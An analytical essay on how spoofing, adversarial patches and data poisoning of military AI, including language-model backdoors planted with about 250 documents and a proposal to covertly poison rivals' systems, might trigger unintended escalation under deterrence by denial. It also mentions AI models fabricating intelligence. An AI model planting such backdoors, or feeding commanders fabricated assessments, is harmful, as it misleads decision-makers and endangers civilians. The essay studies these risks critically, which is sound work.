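# Escalation risk from corrupted military information: how AI-driven error could destabilise deterrence by denial

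## Deterrence by denial and the argument that corrupted information undermines it

Deterrence means trying to stop a rival from doing something, usually attacking, by shaping what it expects to happen if it does. The political scientist Erica Lonergan, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, holds that a deterring state must combine credible threats with assurances, so that the rival expects trouble if it acts and none if it holds back. The assurances matter because a government that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason for restraint. Lonergan (2025) stresses in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a deterrent threat works or fails according to how the adversary perceives it. Even a strong army will not deter a rival whose leaders believe it is weak.

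### Denial and punishment

In 1959 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence in a short Princeton monograph, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*. He made the distinction part of a wider theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961). A state that practises deterrence by punishment threatens to retaliate after an attack, even if the attack succeeds. A state that practises deterrence by denial tries to convince the attacker that the attack itself would probably fail or bring unacceptable losses.

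An island state that fears invasion across a strait could rely on denial, lining its coast with sea mines and mobile missiles that would sink most of the troop ships before they land. Or it could rely on punishment, leaving the beaches lightly defended and announcing that it will answer any invasion by destroying the invader's ports and oil terminals. The best-known historical case of punishment is the American threat to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, counts the credibility of that threat among NATO's main strategic problems.

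Snyder broke the attacker's calculation into four parts: how much it values the objective, what the defender's possible responses would cost it, how likely each response is, and its chance of winning the objective against each one. Punishment works mainly on the expected cost. Denial works mainly on the chance of winning. (The line isn't perfectly clean, since missiles that sink a fleet also impose a cost.)

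Deterrence by denial therefore requires more information than deterrence by punishment. For punishment to work, according to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), the attacker has to know that the defender's weapons can reach it and get past its defences, and has to understand what the defender cares about and which acts would bring retaliation. Those facts are fairly coarse, and a government that knows its rival keeps nuclear missiles on submarines doesn't need most of the finer details. For denial to work, the attacker has to forecast a battle, which gives it much more to get wrong: how many ships will get through, how many interceptors the defender will have left on the third day, and which side will find the other first.

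The defender also needs good information, and needs it early. The Marine Corps Association's *State of Deterrence by Denial* argues that a defender must identify the battlefield before the battle begins and place its forces to "detect aggression quickly enough to do something about it". A denial force that learns of an invasion only after the enemy has landed has mostly failed, whereas a punishment force can still retaliate.

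### Denial as government policy

Australia has tied its defence policy to denial more explicitly than most countries. In 2023 the government adopted a "strategy of denial", which it defined, as quoted by the Lowy Institute, as a defensive approach to stop an adversary from coercing other states by force. In 2024 it made this the cornerstone of defence planning. The current version, the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026), was published on 16 April 2026 and keeps that strategy. The government sets the Australian Defence Force five tasks, one of which is to "deter through denial any potential adversary's attempt to project power against Australia" through the country's northern approaches. The Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) treats the new document as largely a continuation of the 2024 one, with more money for uncrewed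 systems, missile defence and long-range weapons.

The Australian Department of Defence's *National Defence Strategy* (2024) describes the strategy of denial as changing a rival's "belief" that force would achieve its aims with acceptable losses. To deter, it states, Australia must among other things signal its "high level of situational awareness" in the surrounding region, meaning its knowledge of who is where and what they are doing. Sensors therefore contribute to deterrence as well as helping Australian forces fight, since an adversary that expects to be detected should rate its chances of success lower.

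The United States has moved the same way. The US Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), dated 23 January, promises a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan to the South China Sea. It aims to make clear that aggression "will fail and is therefore not worth attempting in the first place", which it calls the essence of deterrence by denial. The Washington Times (2026) traces the approach to a 2021 book by Elbridge Colby, now the under secretary of defense for policy, and reports that critics find it defeatist. Taiwan is the obvious test of such a defence, although the strategy doesn't mention it directly, as CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* points out.

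The same US strategy retains deterrence by punishment, calling for the ability to carry out devastating strikes anywhere in the world and for a modernised nuclear arsenal. It also calls on allies to contribute to the denial effort. The Strategist's *NDS 2026* interprets the Australian strategy as a response to that request, with Australia adopting a denial posture within a US-led coalition. If so, false information in one country's systems could affect several governments at once.

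Official strategies are good evidence of how governments want deterrence to work, but much weaker evidence of how leaders in Beijing or elsewhere judge their chances of success.

### From an event to a commander's decision

Suppose a bomber takes off from an airfield 1,500 kilometres away. A long-range radar picks up echoes from it, and software joins successive echoes into a track, a record with a position, a speed and a heading. Another program, now often a machine-learning model trained on past examples, attaches a label such as "bomber" or "airliner". A data link, a radio or satellite channel between units, carries the track to a headquarters, where more software merges it with satellite images, intercepted signals and reports from ships. A decision support system, software that gathers and analyses information and recommends actions to a human commander, then ranks the threat and proposes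 a response. According to Lonergan, AI at this last stage can, among other things, offer insights, recommend and model courses of action, and look for flaws in them. The commander sees a symbol on a map with a suggestion beside it, several processing steps removed from the radar echo.

Australia is buying every link in this chain. In the spending plan that the Australian Department of Defence (2026) released with the new strategy, the A$21–30 billion for missile defence covers the Jindalee Operational Radar Network, which watches the northern approaches, and a joint system for managing air battles. Another A$14–19 billion goes to command and control, including the networks the forces would use in combat. When Defence Minister Richard Marles (2026) launched the strategy in his *Speech to the National Press Club*, he stressed satellite links in particular, saying that assured access to communications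 through space is now "foundational to military effectiveness".

The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* puts the cost of a further network of fixed and mobile undersea sensors at A$5.6–8.3 billion between 2025 and 2040. The commentary adds that the network extends Australian awareness into waters that nuclear-armed competitors consider essential, and that how those competitors interpret a capability matters as much as what it does. Even a sensor that works perfectly can therefore unsettle a rival.

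### The claim about injected error

Shaza Arif's *Understanding Adversarial AI* briefly argues that this machinery could undermine deterrence. The article appeared in December 2025 in The Forge, a website that the Australian Department of Defence runs for professional military writing, though the views are Arif's own and not the department's. Most of the article concerns the battlefield. Someone who tampers with a machine-learning system, through its training data or the inputs it later receives, might misdirect an army's strikes or cause a navy's sonar software to confuse friendly ships with hostile ones.

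Arif describes deterrence as a strategy of perceptions, in which each side judges its relative advantage, its likelihood of success, and the other's intentions and thresholds. Spoofed radars (radars that accept a false signal as real), misclassified surveillance and compromised communication links feed false information into those judgments. A commander who acts on it may set off a clash that neither government planned. Arif calls this "escalation not by intent but by maliciously injected error", where escalation means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict.

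The argument is plausible, but the article offers little else to support it. The strategic claim takes up one paragraph, with no data, worked case or estimate of how often any of the steps would occur. Arif cites the war in Ukraine, the India–Pakistan clash of May 2025 and the conflict between Iran and Israel as places where new technologies were used, but identifies no instance in any of them of a manipulated AI system causing escalation. The wording is also inconsistent in its certainty. Bad inputs "will" lead to misinterpretation, decisions based on them "can" bring unintended escalation, and in the next sentence the probability of escalation has increased. The remedies proposed later in the article don't supply the missing evidence.

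The argument also conflates two mistakes. A would-be attacker may wrongly believe it would win and start a war it would have avoided with accurate information, or a defender may wrongly believe it is under attack and strike first. Denial, as Snyder described it, concerns the attacker's estimate of its chances. Most of Arif's examples involve a military whose own sensors have failed, which fits the defender's false alarm better.

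In a third case, which looks similar, the attacker correctly concludes that the defender has become weaker, because it can blind the defender's radars at will. Deterrence may well fail in that case, but the cause would be a change in the balance of forces rather than an error, and the attacker would be starting a war it intended to start.

It is also not obvious that AI weakens deterrence on balance. Lonergan sets out the case that deterrence tends to fail when states misread each other, so tools that help them judge a rival's capabilities and intentions more accurately should strengthen it. This depends on the algorithms being reliable and their data reasonably free of bias, which Arif doubts. Lonergan also cites Edward Geist, who thinks AI may favour the deceiver and finds this partly reassuring, because a state that can't trust its information about an enemy's nuclear forces can't count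 on destroying them in a first strike and so has less reason to try. Geist's point concerns deterrence by punishment, through nuclear retaliation, but some of it also applies to denial, because an attacker unsure how a battle would go may hold back. It does not address the risk that a defender will act on a false warning.

### The claim as five premises

Arif writes about injected error, meaning error that an adversary or third party deliberately causes in someone else's information. Unforced errors, the kind with no adversary behind them, such as an outdated database or an AI model's invention, can send a commander down the same path. Corrupted information covers both. Laid out step by step, Arif's claim needs five things to be true:

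1. Denial works through estimates of whether an attack would succeed.
2. Those estimates, and warnings of attack, pass through systems that an adversary can corrupt.
3. The corruption can be large enough to change a decision.
4. Checks fail to catch it in time.
5. The rival answers the resulting act with more force.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. The Australian and American governments accept the first as doctrine, but a leader who attacks out of desperation, expecting to lose, hasn't made the kind of estimate that denial is supposed to influence. The second depends partly on which facts leaders use to judge their chances. Spoofing can put a false aircraft on a screen but can't easily hide a shipyard's output over ten years, so an adversary has little to corrupt if leaders rely mostly on slow-changing, visible facts like that output.

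The third premise concerns the size of the error's effect. One false track among two hundred real ones may change nothing, but the same track heading for the capital on a quiet night might change a great deal. The fourth fails whenever an operator notices a conflicting reading from a second sensor or calls someone to check. The fifth may fail because a government that has lost an aircraft to a missile fired by mistake may accept an apology. The Pentagon's strategy includes a wider range of military contacts with China for deconfliction and de-escalation, which bear on this last premise.

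The claim requires every step to occur, so modest doubts about each one make the whole sequence much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one false signal in ten is serious enough to change a decision, that checks miss one in ten of those, and that the rival hits back harder in one in ten of the remaining cases. Then one false signal in a thousand ends in escalation. A military that meets 500 false signals a year would expect one such episode every two years on average, and how worrying that is depends on how severe the episode is.

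The odds at the different steps probably rise together in a crisis, because an adversary has more reason to interfere, commanders have less time to check, and the other side is readier to shoot. If each of the three odds rises from one in ten to three in ten, their product rises from 1 in 1,000 to 27 in 1,000. A rate measured in quiet years could therefore be far too low for the weeks when two forces are already on alert.

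## How false information enters military sensors, communications and AI

Arif's argument requires an adversary to insert false information at some point between a radar echo and a commander's screen. Every part of that path is vulnerable in principle, but some parts are much harder to corrupt than others. Someone has forged position broadcasts to show two warships outside a naval base that were not there. But as of late 2025, nobody had publicly fooled the image-recognition software behind a working imaging radar, despite many papers on how one might do it.

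### Injected errors, unforced errors and jamming

Sensor systems can produce false information without enemy interference. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the American research institute RAND, reviews the accident investigators' findings. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software changed the woman's label at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never calculated that she was walking into the car's path. A military program that merges radar tracks could fail in the same way, and for the first hour or so operators might be unable to tell whether a bug or sabotage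 had caused the wrong track.

Jamming drowns a satellite-navigation signal or a radio link in noise. The receiver usually shows that it has lost the signal, so the crew knows to fall back on a chart or another radio. Spoofing gives the crew a false position that looks normal, and if that position drifts slowly away from the true one, the display shows no sudden jump.

Armies have long used dummy guns, false radio traffic and camouflage to deceive human observers. Deceiving machines also predates modern AI. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force collected readings from sensors in the jungles of Laos and processed them by computer to find North Vietnamese supplies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that this expensive project was mildly successful at best and that the enemy spoofed it easily.

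### What an adversary can falsify at each stage

False information can enter at the sensor. Decoys such as inflatable missile launchers can deceive it, and a transmitter can do much the same electronically by sending false echoes to a radar. Zhang and colleagues point out that a suitable transmitter could put false information anywhere in a radar image and could fool the human analyst as well as the software. They reason that an adversary with this ability has little use for techniques that fool only the AI. One such technique is an evasion attack, in which the adversary changes how an object looks, for instance with a printed pattern on a truck's roof, so that a trained model misses or mislabels it while a person still sees a truck.

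An intruder might alter a message on the data link, replay an old one or block a new one. If an air-defence battery never receives the message that a friendly aircraft is returning, its crew sees an unidentified aircraft approaching. Encryption and authentication make military messages hard to forge but don't prevent blocking. Civil radio broadcasts that militaries also monitor have much less protection. Merchant ships, for example, broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and nothing in the message proves that it came from the ship it names.

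The next step is fusion, in which software combines several sources and has to decide whether two reports describe one object or two. A single false contact can look independently confirmed if it arrives by two routes, such as from a patrol aircraft and from an ally that received the aircraft's report. Fusion is also the best place to catch a falsehood, because an adversary has to fool several sensors in ways that agree, and a printed pattern that fools a camera, for example, has no effect on a radar.

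Analysis after fusion increasingly involves language models. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Data poisoning corrupts what a model learns in training or what it looks up to answer a question. For example, a target-recognition model trained on mislabelled pictures might mistake friendly vehicles for hostile ones.

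The material a model looks up is often public. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes how Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, typically begins with a fake witness, often in an AI-generated video, who tells a plausible story that is hard to verify. Russian operators have also cloned Wikipedia-style reference sites and set up fake think tanks. Viewers may forget the video within a week, but the pages stay online, and an AI system may find them years later. The risk is greatest for subjects with little other coverage, which could easily include an obscure airfield or a minor militia.

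Synthetic images and text can also go straight into a commander's reports. A forged satellite photograph might show missile launchers leaving their garrison, or a fabricated message might imitate a rival general's style. The usual remedy is to check another source, but Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), that analysts and AI systems now draw on many of the same reference works and datasets. If someone has corrupted one of these, an analyst who checks the AI's answer against it may find the false answer confirmed. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* lists target misidentification and unintended escalation among the possible results when such systems fail, even where a human remains formally in control.

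An attacker can also break into the network and edit the data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) judges that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically designed ones, provided the attacker already has access. Such access is hard to gain on a classified military network, and Zhang and colleagues observe that an intruder who has it can do more destructive things than subtly alter a picture.

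### Spoofing outside the laboratory

In June 2021 AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen sailing up to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported at the time that webcams showed both ships still at the quay in Odesa. Someone had forged the tracks, and Moscow would have taken the provocation seriously had it been real. Days later Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russian ships and aircraft shadowed it. The forgery seems to have changed nothing, probably because it was easy to check. Russia's coastal radars would have shown no ships at the forged positions.

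Interference with satellite navigation has since become routine in some waters. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data firm Windward counted close to 1,000 affected ships a day in and around the Gulf. Tracking data placed one of them, the tanker Front Eagle, on dry land in Iran. Two days later it collided with another tanker near the Strait of Hormuz. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgment by one of the ships, so the interference may not have contributed. Several governments blame Russia for similar interference in the Baltic region. In January 2025 a Ryanair airliner broke off its approach to Vilnius and diverted to Warsaw after its crew encountered satellite navigation interference.

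Counts like Windward's show that false positions reach users in large numbers, although they don't cleanly separate jamming from spoofing. They mostly concern merchant ships and airliners, and are weaker evidence about warships, which carry navigation systems that don't depend on civil satellite signals. But a navy that uses AIS to identify harmless traffic nearby still receives the false positions that merchant ships broadcast. None of these episodes involved a commander using force because of a false position.

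### Hiding objects from image recognition

Researchers have written much more about evasion attacks than about any other part of this subject, and much of their work looks alarming. In one well-known demonstration, image-recognition software mistook a patterned plastic turtle for a rifle. Zhang and colleagues at RAND wanted to know how well such attacks would work outside a laboratory. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from American surveillance, then tried it themselves with a Jeep, a drone and printed patterns.

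The team gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of the three detection models. When the team inserted the patterns digitally, detection fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patterns stopped working once the drone climbed above roughly 100 feet, because they were too small in the image for the camera to resolve. For realistic surveillance distances, which the team put at up to 250 kilometres, an attacker would plausibly need patterns at least the size of a football field.

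A moving vehicle has a further problem. Suppose that a pattern works in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second the software still finds the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. (The sum spreads the failures evenly. Neighbouring frames look alike, so in practice the misses might bunch together and leave longer gaps.)

The RAND team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that older ways of hiding them are often cheaper and work better. This seems right for the attacks the team tested, but the experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and some of the obstacles to such attacks have since shrunk.

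In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). The detector's average confidence that it had found a vehicle fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. Patterns on the roof generally worked better than patterns on the ground, but the ground patterns had been stronger in digital tests, so an attacker who relied on simulation would have picked the weaker design. Woo and Lee tested only one older detector, YOLOv3, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about it. Whether lower confidence leads to a missed car also depends on the cut-off that the operator has chosen. Even so, their results suggest that RAND's limit of 100 feet is specific to particular cameras, patterns and models. Large surveillance aircraft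 work from much farther away than 60 metres, though a small drone might fly that low.

Other work from August 2026 gives mixed evidence. In a test for *ARMOR* (2026) using palm-sized toy vehicles with pull-back motors, printed patterns lowered an undefended detector's confidence to 0.11, even when the vehicles moved fast enough to blur. The confidence of a detector trained to resist such attacks stayed at 0.59. *ColorFD* (2026) presents an attack that works without access to the target model's internals, which weakens RAND's point about how much an attacker must know, but its physical test used four model aircraft and a stationary camera.

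*When appearance and motion disagree* (November 2026) comes closest to a real naval problem, uncrewed boats disguised as harmless craft. When the attacker had full knowledge of the camera software, a printable pattern on the hull hid the boat from a small detector in 6 of 33 images (18%) and from a larger one in 8 of 35 (23%). The rate dropped to between 5% and 8% against a detector of a different design that the attacker had not prepared for. Glare and spray raised the attacker's success rate by up to 22 percentage points in the worst conditions. The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the pattern never led the software to label a boat as harmless. When the camera software missed a boat, radar still tracked it, and a simple consistency check would flag a radar track with no matching camera detection.

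The boat experiment suggests that making software mistake friendly ships for hostile ones, as in Arif's example, is considerably harder than hiding an object, because the model has to make one particular error rather than simply fail.

The evidence is even thinner for synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Zhang and colleagues simulated metal reflectors on vehicles and saw their model's accuracy score fall from 57% to 32%. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score recovered to 56%. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, deceived a radar-image classifier 69.1% of the time with four simulated reflectors, without assuming, as earlier studies had, that the attacker knows the radar's viewing angle. They acknowledge that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack and that every evaluation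 in the field is a simulation. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, see strong potential for carrying out their own version with electronic jamming, but this is still a prediction.

RAND's finding that retraining undoes an attack is reassuring for a long war, but in a two-day crisis an attack may only have to work once. The study estimates that software updates take hours and retraining personnel takes weeks, but that the time needed to notice an attack is highly variable and depends partly on luck.

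The larger gap is in research on decoys and false detections. RAND deliberately left these to future work, and most later experiments also try to hide objects from detection. A defender's false alarm requires a system to detect something that isn't there, so the best-studied evasion attacks are not the ones most likely to start a war by mistake.

### How little it takes to poison a language model

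Until recently, researchers on data poisoning usually assumed that an attacker had to control some fixed share of the training data. This made large models seem harder to poison, since even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a lot of text to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

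Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The affected models produced nonsense after the trigger and wrote normally without it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

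The team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Here the trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

A government could easily plant 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

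The study shows that size alone doesn't protect a model, but making a model produce gibberish is still far from making it give a false assessment of Chinese missile strength. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. They say that more complicated behaviour might need more documents. They didn't test whether the planted behaviour survives the full post-training that commercial models go through, and in their smaller experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened it. An attacker would also have to get the trigger into the model's input at the right moment.

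### What AI changes

A corrupted model can repeat the same mistake wherever a military has installed it, whereas older deceptions, such as dummy tanks, usually fooled one audience at a time. The mistake could also affect several militaries, since they may be using versions of the same few models. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, published by the legal and security publication Lawfare, list the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI decision support, and mention reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Two headquarters that consult the same model, or models trained on much the same text, may get the same wrong answer and treat their agreement as confirmation.

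Shared models also make an attacker's preparation easier. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries don't need to breach the Pentagon's systems, because they can study the publicly released models on which those systems are built. In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues used varying amounts of inside information to attack a simple image classifier with 73% accuracy. Complete knowledge cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data, and had to practise on a home-made substitute, still cut it to 18%. Secrecy therefore helped only a little, at least for a small model in a purely digital test. The team still recommends protecting model parameters and training data, because each missing piece of information makes an attack slower and more expensive.

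Hershkovitz argues that adversaries can often cause harm with few resources, while defenders need many for detection, verification and restoration. Language models can produce plausible text in any language at almost no cost, so an operation that once needed a staff of forgers might now need one or two people. Checking an internet-sized training set for a few hundred bad documents has not become cheaper to the same degree.

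Machines also make mistakes that no person would. When the RAND team added faint static to a recording of the sentence "we plan on retreating", speech-recognition software transcribed it as "continue forward". A human listener would hear nothing wrong and so would have no reason to question the transcript. But in the team's tests on software that identifies speakers, this kind of attack lowered accuracy only from 82% to 70%, while simply reducing the recording's sampling rate, and so its level of detail, lowered it to 32%. The attack also didn't work reliably when the recording was played through a loudspeaker to a microphone. Other researchers have since managed this with success rates of 70–100%, though typically in a quiet room with the microphone next to the loudspeaker.

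Humans may not check radar images at all. Lemeire and colleagues note that people find these images hard to interpret, so a military is likely to rely on software to read them. An attacker then does not need to keep the manipulation inconspicuous.

AI can also help detect deception. Software can continuously compare every camera detection with every radar track, the check that exposed the disguised boats. A military that uses AI this way may well be harder to fool than one that relies on a tired watch officer. But using AI to replace the second sensor will make a military easier to fool.

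### Data poisoning as a weapon

Hershkovitz sees data poisoning as already a danger to states. Institutions collect the corrupted material themselves as they build and run AI, so an attacker needs neither access to a protected system, as hacking usually does, nor someone to read the material, as propaganda does. Poisoning can also lie dormant until a crisis, which leaves a defender unsure whether a model is clean. Hershkovitz wants governments to record where their data comes from, to test how analysts behave when AI outputs are plausible but wrong, and to assume that some poisoning will occur.

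The general mechanism is well supported, but the military threat is extrapolated. None of the four cases that Hershkovitz puts first shows an adversary corrupting a military system. One is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, and another is a research exercise on doses of the blood-thinner warfarin. The third concerns changes to Wikipedia and to LAION, a public collection of images. The fourth, the Russian-linked Pravda network, is a real state-level campaign to place manipulated content where AI systems may absorb it.

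Bresnick and Probasco also argue that as armed forces rely more on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a more attractive military strategy. They add that this could have profound consequences for civilians, who use much of the same data.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that American agencies covertly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia, in peacetime if necessary. The Lieber Institute, a centre at the West Point military academy, published the paper, but the views are his own. He would have the agencies act under the law on covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. He thinks the most effective method, and the riskiest, is to recruit an engineer who works on the rival's system.

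Conti acknowledges that China and Russia are developing ways to screen their data and monitor their models, and that they could retaliate in kind. He considers the United States particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He adds that if a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner might blame Washington. The law is also unsettled. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers whether poisoning China's AI would breach the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, and finds that this depends on the outcome the United States intends, particularly whether it means to coerce.

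Conti's proposal is weakest in its treatment of error. It lists "increasing the risk of operational miscalculation" among the benefits and mentions misfires as one result. That might be an advantage during a war, but before one, a rival's misfire could hit an American ship. Conti's answer is to design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. However, the United States couldn't easily test such a trigger inside a rival's classified system, and the rival might retrain or repurpose the model without the United States finding out.

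Lemeire and colleagues observe that attacks on AI are appealing partly because, unlike missile or laser attacks, they don't tend to escalate into physical conflict. This is plausible for the attack itself, since few governments would go to war over a corrupted dataset, but it doesn't account for what the owner of the corrupted system might then do by mistake.

Conti also hopes that a rival that discovers the tampering will stop trusting its targeting software and go back to slower human judgment. He counts the delay as a military gain for the United States. In a crisis, the delay might have a greater benefit, because officers who distrust their software have a reason to check before they fire.

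## How a false picture changes the perceived balance of forces

A false radar track or a poisoned database weakens deterrence by denial only if it changes what a government decides to do. Whether it does depends on the perceived balance of forces, which is what a state believes about its own and its rival's ability to win a given fight. A potential attacker must care about that balance, and the false information must shift its estimate enough to change its decision.

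### The expectation of a quick victory

John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) is still the standard work on why deterrence fails between armies without nuclear weapons. It examines Germany's decision to attack France in 1940 and the wars between Israel and Egypt, among other cases. Mearsheimer distinguishes three strategies open to an attacker. A blitzkrieg seeks a quick and decisive victory, a war of attrition wears the enemy down over months or years, and a limited-aims attack seizes a piece of territory and then defends it. His central claim, restated in acTVism's *Episode 1 Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026), is that deterrence will fail if a state thinks a blitzkrieg will work. A state that expects only a war of attrition usually holds back.

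Germany's generals behaved as this account predicts. Mearsheimer said in an interview with Strategic Studies Quarterly (2018) that they kept Hitler from attacking France soon after Poland fell in September 1939 because they doubted the attack would succeed. James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School writes in the same issue that Hitler attacked once he believed a blitzkrieg would bring a rapid collapse, and that France was out of the war in about six weeks.

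Hitler's belief turned out to be right, but it could have led to the same attack if it had been wrong. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who also wrote for that issue, regards the expectation of a quick victory with fairly small losses as close to a necessary condition for one modern state to attack another, and he stresses that the expectation need not be accurate. It is not a sufficient condition, since many states could easily beat a neighbour but never try.

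Mearsheimer and Mueller explain Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 differently. For Mearsheimer, Japan's leaders thought their chances were low but went to war anyway for political reasons, as Egypt's leaders did when they attacked Israel in 1973. Mueller thinks the Japanese leaders could not bear to call off their war in China, and so embraced the idea that lightning attacks would demoralise the Americans and British into an armistice. On either account, the political motive came before the military estimate. Better intelligence about American shipyards would probably not have stopped them, and they did not need false intelligence to go ahead. The premise that denial works by influencing attackers' estimates of success therefore seems sound for many attackers but weak for desperate ones.

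Mearsheimer told the journal in July 2018 that AI and autonomous weapons add something new to warfare but make conventional deterrence neither more nor less likely to work. This was well before armies had language models to summarise intelligence. In the same interview, he said he did not know whether armies' dependence on vulnerable communications networks would give an advantage to the side that struck first.

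### How large the error has to be

A small model helps with the size of the error. Suppose that an attacker gains V if it wins, loses L if it fails, and has S if it leaves things as they are. Its estimated chance of success is p. Attacking is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average, and the attacker goes ahead if this exceeds S, which is the same as saying:

p > (S + L) / (V + L)

If V and L are both 100 and S is 0, the cut-off is 0.5. When the true chance of success is 0.35, an attack is worth 35 − 65 = −30, so a well-informed government does not attack. But if corrupted information raises the government's estimate to 0.60, the attack appears to be worth 60 − 40 = +20, and the government orders it even though the defence is adequate. These numbers, like all the others in the model, are illustrative, because nobody has measured what a real government stands to gain or lose in these units.

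One bad source could cause an error of that size if the forecast depends heavily on it. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of crossing a strait and, once across, a 70% chance of holding a beach. Its overall chance of success is then 35%. If a target-recognition model misses many of the defender's mobile missile launchers, the attacker might put its chance of crossing at 86%, and its overall estimate would rise to 60% although nothing about the fighting on the beach had changed.

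Whether the error leads to war depends on how close the attacker already was to attacking. If the true chance is 0.10, the same 25-point error raises the attacker's estimate to 0.35, still well short of the cut-off, but if the true chance is 0.48, an error of three points would be enough.

The cut-off also changes with S. Mueller points out that deterrence depends on making war look worse than the alternative, so S matters as well as p. A government that is fairly content, with S at 40, has a cut-off of 0.70 and would not attack even on the false estimate of 0.60. One that expects to lose 40 by waiting has a cut-off of 0.30, so it attacks even on the true figure of 0.35. That is roughly Japan's position in 1941 as Mearsheimer describes it. Mueller adds that threats meant to deter can make the other side feel less secure. In the model, such a threat lowers S along with p, and a lower S makes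 an attack more likely.

The same calculation applies to Mearsheimer's point about speed. If winning would take years and cost so much that V falls to 20, the cut-off rises to 0.83. False information then has to make victory look quick as well as likely. An error that overstates the attacker's fleet by a few ships may not do that, but one that hides the defender's reserves might.

Experts often disagree about the balance of forces even when their information has not been corrupted. In a 1982 article, Mearsheimer argued that the Soviet Union could not win quickly in Europe. Military Strategy Magazine criticises the article, along with most analyses made during the Cold War, for not assessing NATO's overall capability from its actual doctrine, force structures and plans. When experts differ this much, a planted error might not stand out. But leaders who hear several conflicting estimates are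 also less likely to base a decision to go to war on one of them, unless it is the one they were hoping for.

### Overstated and understated strength

A false picture can overstate or understate the strength of either side. The consequences depend on which government believes it.

| False belief | If the attacker believes it | If the defender believes it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is stronger than it is | It may attack an adequate defence | It may strike first, give in or mobilise needlessly |
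| The attacker is weaker than it is | It holds back from a war it might win | It may leave its defences too thin |
| The defender is stronger than it is | It holds back from a war it might win | It may leave its defences too thin or refuse a sensible compromise |
| The defender is weaker than it is | It may attack an adequate defence | It may strike first, give in or mobilise needlessly |

Some misjudgements of the balance of forces prevent war. A potential attacker that overestimates the defence is deterred, which is why weak states have often bluffed about their strength.

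This is a problem for Arif's claim about maliciously injected error. A defender with access to a rival's intelligence systems would normally use it to look stronger, and would have little reason to make the rival overconfident. The attacker's dangerous mistake is more likely to arise without an adversary's interference, such as from an AI model's fabrication or a staff officer's flattery, or to be planted by a third party that wants the two states to fight (catalytic escalation).

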